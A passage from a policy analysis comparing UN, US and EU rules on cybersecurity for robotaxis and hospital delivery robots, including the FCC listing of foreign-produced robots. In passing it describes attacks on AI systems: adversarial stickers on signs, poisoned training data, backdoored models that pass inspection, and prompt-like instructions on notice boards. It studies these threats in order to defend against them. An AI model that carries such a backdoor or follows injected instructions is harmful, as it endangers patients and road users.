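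The rules come in two legal forms. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and it covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A parallel global technical regulation suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but it takes effect in a country only once that country writes it into national law. *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) lists the global regulation's main elements as testing in simulation, on tracks and on real roads; a safety case; and monitoring and reporting after the cars enter service.

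UN regulations normally take effect some months after adoption, so Regulation 185 should apply from around the beginning of 2027. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework".

The forum hasn't settled what to do about delivery robots. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), its experts have proposed 92 amendments across 88 older regulations to fit driverless vehicles, and concluded that urban shuttles and delivery robots may need to be considered as a future vehicle category. A robot that never leaves the hospital would still be outside these rules.

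### Do the vehicle rules cover stickers and poisoned data?

An annex to Regulation 155 lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, including attacks on communications, updates, the company's servers, and the vehicle's data and code. The list includes false satellite positioning messages, and an amendment in force since January 2024 improved the explanations and examples for spoofing. It also includes tampering with what a sensor measures, but the example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. The annex does not list adversarial examples or poisoned training data.

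A carmaker still can't ignore them, because the regulation also requires it to consider "other relevant threats". But it is unclear whether a sticker on a stop sign counts as a cyber threat. UNECE defines cybersecurity as protecting vehicles and their functions from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A manufacturer could argue that the sticker touches no component, and an authority could reply that recognising stop signs is a function of the vehicle and that the attack exploits the software performing it. The authority's reading seems better, since a rule about driverless cars would otherwise miss an attack that researchers have studied for years. Two authorities could still interpret the wording differently, but they have to share their assessment methods with each other, which should narrow the differences over time.

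Poisoning fits the regulation more easily, because training takes place during development, which the management system has to cover, and a purchased dataset is a supplier-related risk. It is less certain that anyone would detect the poisoning. An authority that checks documents and tests one vehicle could see good provenance records and correct behaviour even if the model had a backdoor.

Regulation 185 addresses the problem through safety. A car that misreads an altered sign may be unsafe whoever altered it, so a convincing safety case should cover damaged and misleading signs. This addresses security only indirectly, because an attacker can make a very rare situation happen every day. Monitoring after sale could reveal a backdoor, but probably only after somebody had used it.

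### What US law requires of cars

The United States doesn't apply Regulation 155. The closest US equivalent in content is CISA's vehicle guide, which is voluntary advice for transport companies. JD Supra describes the guide's framework, which breaks an attack into the attacker's way in, the target, the consequence and the real-world outcome. This is useful because it includes the effects of an attack outside the computer system. If an attacker disables a fleet, for instance, the way in may be a stolen login and the target the anti-theft system. The consequence is that the company can't use its vehicles, and the outcome is late deliveries and lost money.

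The binding federal rule is the Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, which bans certain software and hardware with a link to China or Russia. It covers software for automated driving and for a vehicle's outside communications, and the hardware behind those communications. According to the law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, the bans begin with model year 2027 for software and model year 2030 for hardware. Cars from model year 2027 are already on sale, so the software ban has started to take effect.

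The rule doesn't cover vehicles over 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), including heavy driverless trucks. It also sets no standard for software quality, so a car with badly secured code from an American or German supplier can comply.

### EU law for robots

The EU's AI Act is the only law discussed here that names AI-specific threats. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the developer's measures must prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The article doesn't mention prompt injection, although an instruction on a notice board arguably counts as an adversarial example, since it is an input designed to make the model err. The article also doesn't specify how resistant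 a system must be. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, and delays in writing them were a main reason for postponing the requirements.

The Act applies to cars only indirectly. When the European Commission writes new vehicle rules about AI safety components, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. Until it does, Article 15 itself places no duty on robotaxi makers.

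The original Act applied Article 15 directly to machinery, which includes most mobile robots. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed on amendments under which the Commission adds AI requirements to machinery law instead, an arrangement closer to the one for cars. The amendments also postpone the requirements for AI in products by a year.

| Date | What starts to apply to robots in the EU |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: makers report flaws that attackers are exploiting |
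| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in products, originally due on 2 August 2027 |

Even in 2028, the hospital robot's AI may not count as high-risk. That depends on whether the AI performs a safety function and whether the machine needs an outside assessment before sale. The Machinery Regulation requires such an assessment for safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. If the robot's learned model decides when to brake for a patient, it may count as high-risk, though it is unclear whether a model that stops learning before sale is self-evolving. If a separate controller does the braking and the language model only interprets orders, the language model is probably not high-risk.

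A separate controller is the safer design, but choosing it may exempt the maker from the only law that mentions poisoning. Even with that controller, a manipulated language model could send medicines to the wrong ward.

The **Machinery Regulation** replaces an EU directive from 2006. Its safety requirements rarely refer to AI attacks by name, but several closely match the agencies' advice. Connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazard. The maker has to protect safety software from accidental and deliberate corruption, and the machine has to record changes to it. Control systems have to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause danger. A self-evolving system must stay within its defined task and space. For autonomous mobile machines, a remote supervisor may only stop the machine, restart it or bring it to a safe position. This is stricter than most agency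 guidance on remote access, under which organisations should limit what remote staff can do but set those limits themselves.

The **Cyber Resilience Act** covers nearly all products that contain software and connect to other devices or networks, including robots. It excludes medical devices and cars covered by EU vehicle-approval law. From December 2027, makers may not sell a product with known exploitable flaws. The product must have secure factory settings, control who can access it, collect only the data it needs and be able to record security-relevant activity. Makers must also supply security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

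These requirements address the robot takeovers of recent years more directly than Article 15 does. A key shared by every Unitree robot, or a cloud service that let one vacuum's owner reach thousands of other vacuums, would be hard to justify under them. A maker that learns of an exploited flaw has 24 hours to send the authorities a first warning, and this duty also applies to products that were already on sale.

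A robot that a European hospital buys in December 2026 doesn't have to meet most of these requirements and recommendations. The hospital can still make the 2027 requirements, and any of the agencies' recommendations it needs, binding on the supplier by writing them into the purchase contract. The hospital also has its own duties under privacy law, and many hospitals have general cybersecurity duties under the EU's NIS2 Directive.

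### The US listing of foreign-produced robots

On 28 July 2026, the FCC added foreign-produced advanced robotic devices to its Covered List of equipment and services that the government considers an unacceptable security risk. Companies need FCC authorisation to import, market or sell most electronic devices in the United States, and equipment on the list can't receive it.

Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, an analysis by a law firm, breaks the definition into four conditions, all of which a device has to meet:

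1. It can move or navigate on the ground.
2. It can operate at a distance from a human operator, by following commands, responding to sensor data, or both.
3. It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station.
4. It contains a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection, and software that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote commands.

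According to the law firm Pillsbury, the connection must be capable of at least 200 kilobits per second, a speed that even Bluetooth can exceed. The definition therefore covers humanoids, robot dogs, warehouse robots and many vacuum cleaners. It excludes road vehicles, fixed factory arms, medical devices regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration, and drones, which have had their own entry since December 2025. The hospital robot meets all four conditions, and it probably isn't a medical device, because it carries medicines but doesn't treat patients.

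The government's first reason for the listing is that foreign-produced robots create "a supply chain vulnerability that could disrupt U.S. economic and national security", according to a determination quoted in the FCC's notice. The second is that they pose a cybersecurity risk to critical infrastructure and the people who depend on it. The determination cites known flaws in Unitree robots and household vacuums.

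"Foreign-produced" has a precise meaning, which comes from the Buy American Act, a law on government purchasing. To escape the listing, a robot has to be a "domestic end product". The company must manufacture it in the United States, and

cost of American components ÷ cost of all components > 65%

The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Suppose a company in Ohio builds the hospital robot from parts costing $20,000, including $14,000 of American parts. The American share is 70%, so the same robot counts as domestic in 2028 but foreign in 2029.

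Lawyers describe this test differently. Morrison Foerster says that regulators waive the component requirement for commercially available off-the-shelf products, which would let many American-assembled robots qualify with mostly foreign parts. Cleary Trade Watch (2026) mentions no such waiver and warns that a robot assembled in the United States could still count as foreign because of its components. An American maker that depends on Chinese motors might be able to sell its next model only if the waiver applies.

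#### Exceptions and later changes

The listing has large exceptions. The FCC's fact sheet (2026) says that the restriction applies only to new models. People can keep the robots they own, and shops can keep selling models that the FCC has already authorised. The listing also doesn't affect purchases or use by the federal government, so a federal veterans' hospital could apparently buy a new foreign robot that a private hospital could not.

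Makers can apply to the Department of War for conditional approval, but only until 1 January 2028. They have to disclose their owners, suppliers and components, and submit a plan to move production to the United States. According to Sidley, the plan has to include figures for hiring, factory space and investment.

The listing would have prevented even authorised robots already in use from receiving security patches, because FCC rules from December 2025 exclude listed equipment from the usual procedure for changes. FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), issued on the same day as the listing, allows software updates that reduce harm to consumers until at least 1 January 2029, including patches and updates that keep robots working.

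That waiver did not cover hardware changes. In October, the agency allowed them for a robot for the first time, according to *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Intel, which uses the robots in its factories, received the permission, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*. Separate rules took effect on 13 October against devices with certain chips and other logic components made by companies on the Covered List, such as Huawei. Those rules apply wherever the device is assembled.

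On 22 July 2026, the US House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would stop the Defense Department from buying humanoid robots made by foreign adversaries, including China. The bill wouldn't cover wheeled delivery robots or restrict purchases by other federal agencies.

### The controls side by side

| Recommended control | Robotaxi where UN rules apply | Delivery robot in the EU |
|---|---|---|
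| Limits on permissions | Regulation 155 requires protection in proportion to the risks found; Regulation 185 will require a safety case | Narrow remote control from January 2027; access control from December 2027 |
| Limits on data access | Mainly national or EU privacy law | Privacy law now; a duty to collect only necessary data from December 2027 |
| Defence against poisoning and false inputs | No duty by name, only as part of the general risk assessment | Article 15's requirements from August 2028, if the AI counts as high-risk |
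| Monitoring | Continual monitoring and attack logs now; reports on driving performance under Regulation 185 | Reports of exploited flaws now; records of changes to safety software from January 2027; wider security logs from December 2027 |
| Software updates | A certified update process under Regulation 156 | Security updates for a support period, usually at least five years, from December 2027 |

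In the United States, neither the connected-vehicle rule nor the FCC listing requires any of these five controls. An American hospital that wants them has to get them through its contract with the maker.

The binding rules mostly require results, such as protection in proportion to risk, while the agencies' documents describe methods. A manufacturer can therefore use the guidance to show how it meets a legal duty. For example, none of the rules requires two people to approve a fleet-wide stop, but a risk assessment under Regulation 155 should identify a stolen stop command as a danger, and requiring two approvals is one reasonable way to reduce that danger.

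### Should the law judge a robot by where it was made?

Critics of the FCC listing say a robot's origin doesn't show how secure it is. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) wants rules that "target identifiable threats" instead of whole categories of products. It estimates that the FCC's 2026 additions to the Covered List will cost $5.3 billion over five years. That figure also covers products other than robots, such as routers, and CCIA's members would bear some of the cost. Project DISCO, drawing on CCIA's research, adds that equipment from a close ally doesn't raise the same concerns as equipment from an adversary.

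Robot companies disagree about the listing, partly along commercial lines. In *8 Experts Weigh In On The FCC Foreign Robot Ban* (Koetsier, 2026), the head of Ghost Robotics, an American maker of robot dogs, considers the listing crucial and calls spyware on Chinese robots "an active fact". The head of FORT Robotics thinks the listing is too broad and hurts allies. Koetsier also cites research suggesting that prices could triple, from $50,000 to $150,000 for one robot. If that happened, some hospitals would keep older robots longer, including ones with flaws that only new hardware can fix.

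Supporters reasonably argue that technical tests alone are not enough, because the maker can replace a robot's software after an inspector has examined it. A company could pass every test honestly and later receive an order from its government to send a harmful update, which the robot would install because the signature was genuine. Inspecting every update to every model before release would be slow, and it could still miss a backdoor in a model with billions of parameters. The agencies raise the same concern in their advice on data sovereignty.

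This argument is about who controls the maker, however, while the FCC's test is based on where a company manufactures the robot and what the components cost. Sidley notes that the definition of a robot includes the weights of its AI models, yet whether the listing applies depends entirely on the hardware. The Ohio company could download a base model with a backdoor, and its robot would still count as domestic. The parts that matter most for remote access also count for little in the cost calculation. For example, a $50 modem makes up 0.25% of the cost of $20,000 worth of components.

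Four hypothetical new robots show how the approaches differ. The ownership column imagines a rule for robots modelled on the one for connected vehicles.

| Robot | FCC listing | Ownership rule | Technical requirements for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in Germany by a German company, well secured | Blocked without special approval | Allowed | Allowed |
| Made in Ohio from American parts, with one secret key in every robot | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
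| Made in Ohio from American parts, with updates from a Chinese parent company | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed if well secured |
| Made in China by a Chinese company, well secured today | Blocked without special approval | Blocked | Allowed |

An ownership rule combined with technical requirements would block the last three robots and allow the German one. The FCC listing blocks the German robot and allows both Ohio ones. However, the combination would also shut out well-secured Chinese robots whose makers never receive a harmful order, and companies can hide who owns them more easily than where their factories are.

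The listing makes more sense as a response to the government's other concern, the supply chain. If another country stopped exporting robots or parts, American hospitals could be unable to repair their machines, however well the maker had secured them. Place of manufacture is relevant to that risk. The requirement for hiring and investment plans suggests that building up an American industry is also a large part of the purpose. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Covered List as a tool of "security-driven industrial policy" that works very quickly and is hard to reverse in court.

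The listing may be applied more narrowly in practice than it is written. Morrison Foerster reports that the companies with conditional approval for other products are mostly from the United States or allied countries, and that an applicant that relies heavily on China has little chance. If the Department of War treats robots the same way, the German robot would probably receive conditional approval, and the policy would come closer to an ownership rule. But the robot's maker would have to promise to move production to the United States, which has nothing to do with whether the robot's updates are safe.

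Some supporters want the restrictions to go further. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington research institute, warns that thousands of authorised devices across the country still contain components from companies on the Covered List. Robots already in service raise the same difficulty. The FCC's waiver lets their makers keep sending software until at least 2029, so a harmful update could still reach robots that hospitals already own. Ending the updates would usually be worse, because it would leave known flaws unfixed for anyone to exploit. Besides isolating these robots, a hospital can test each update on one robot before installing it on the others, and keep the medicine drawer's lock under a controller that the maker can't update.
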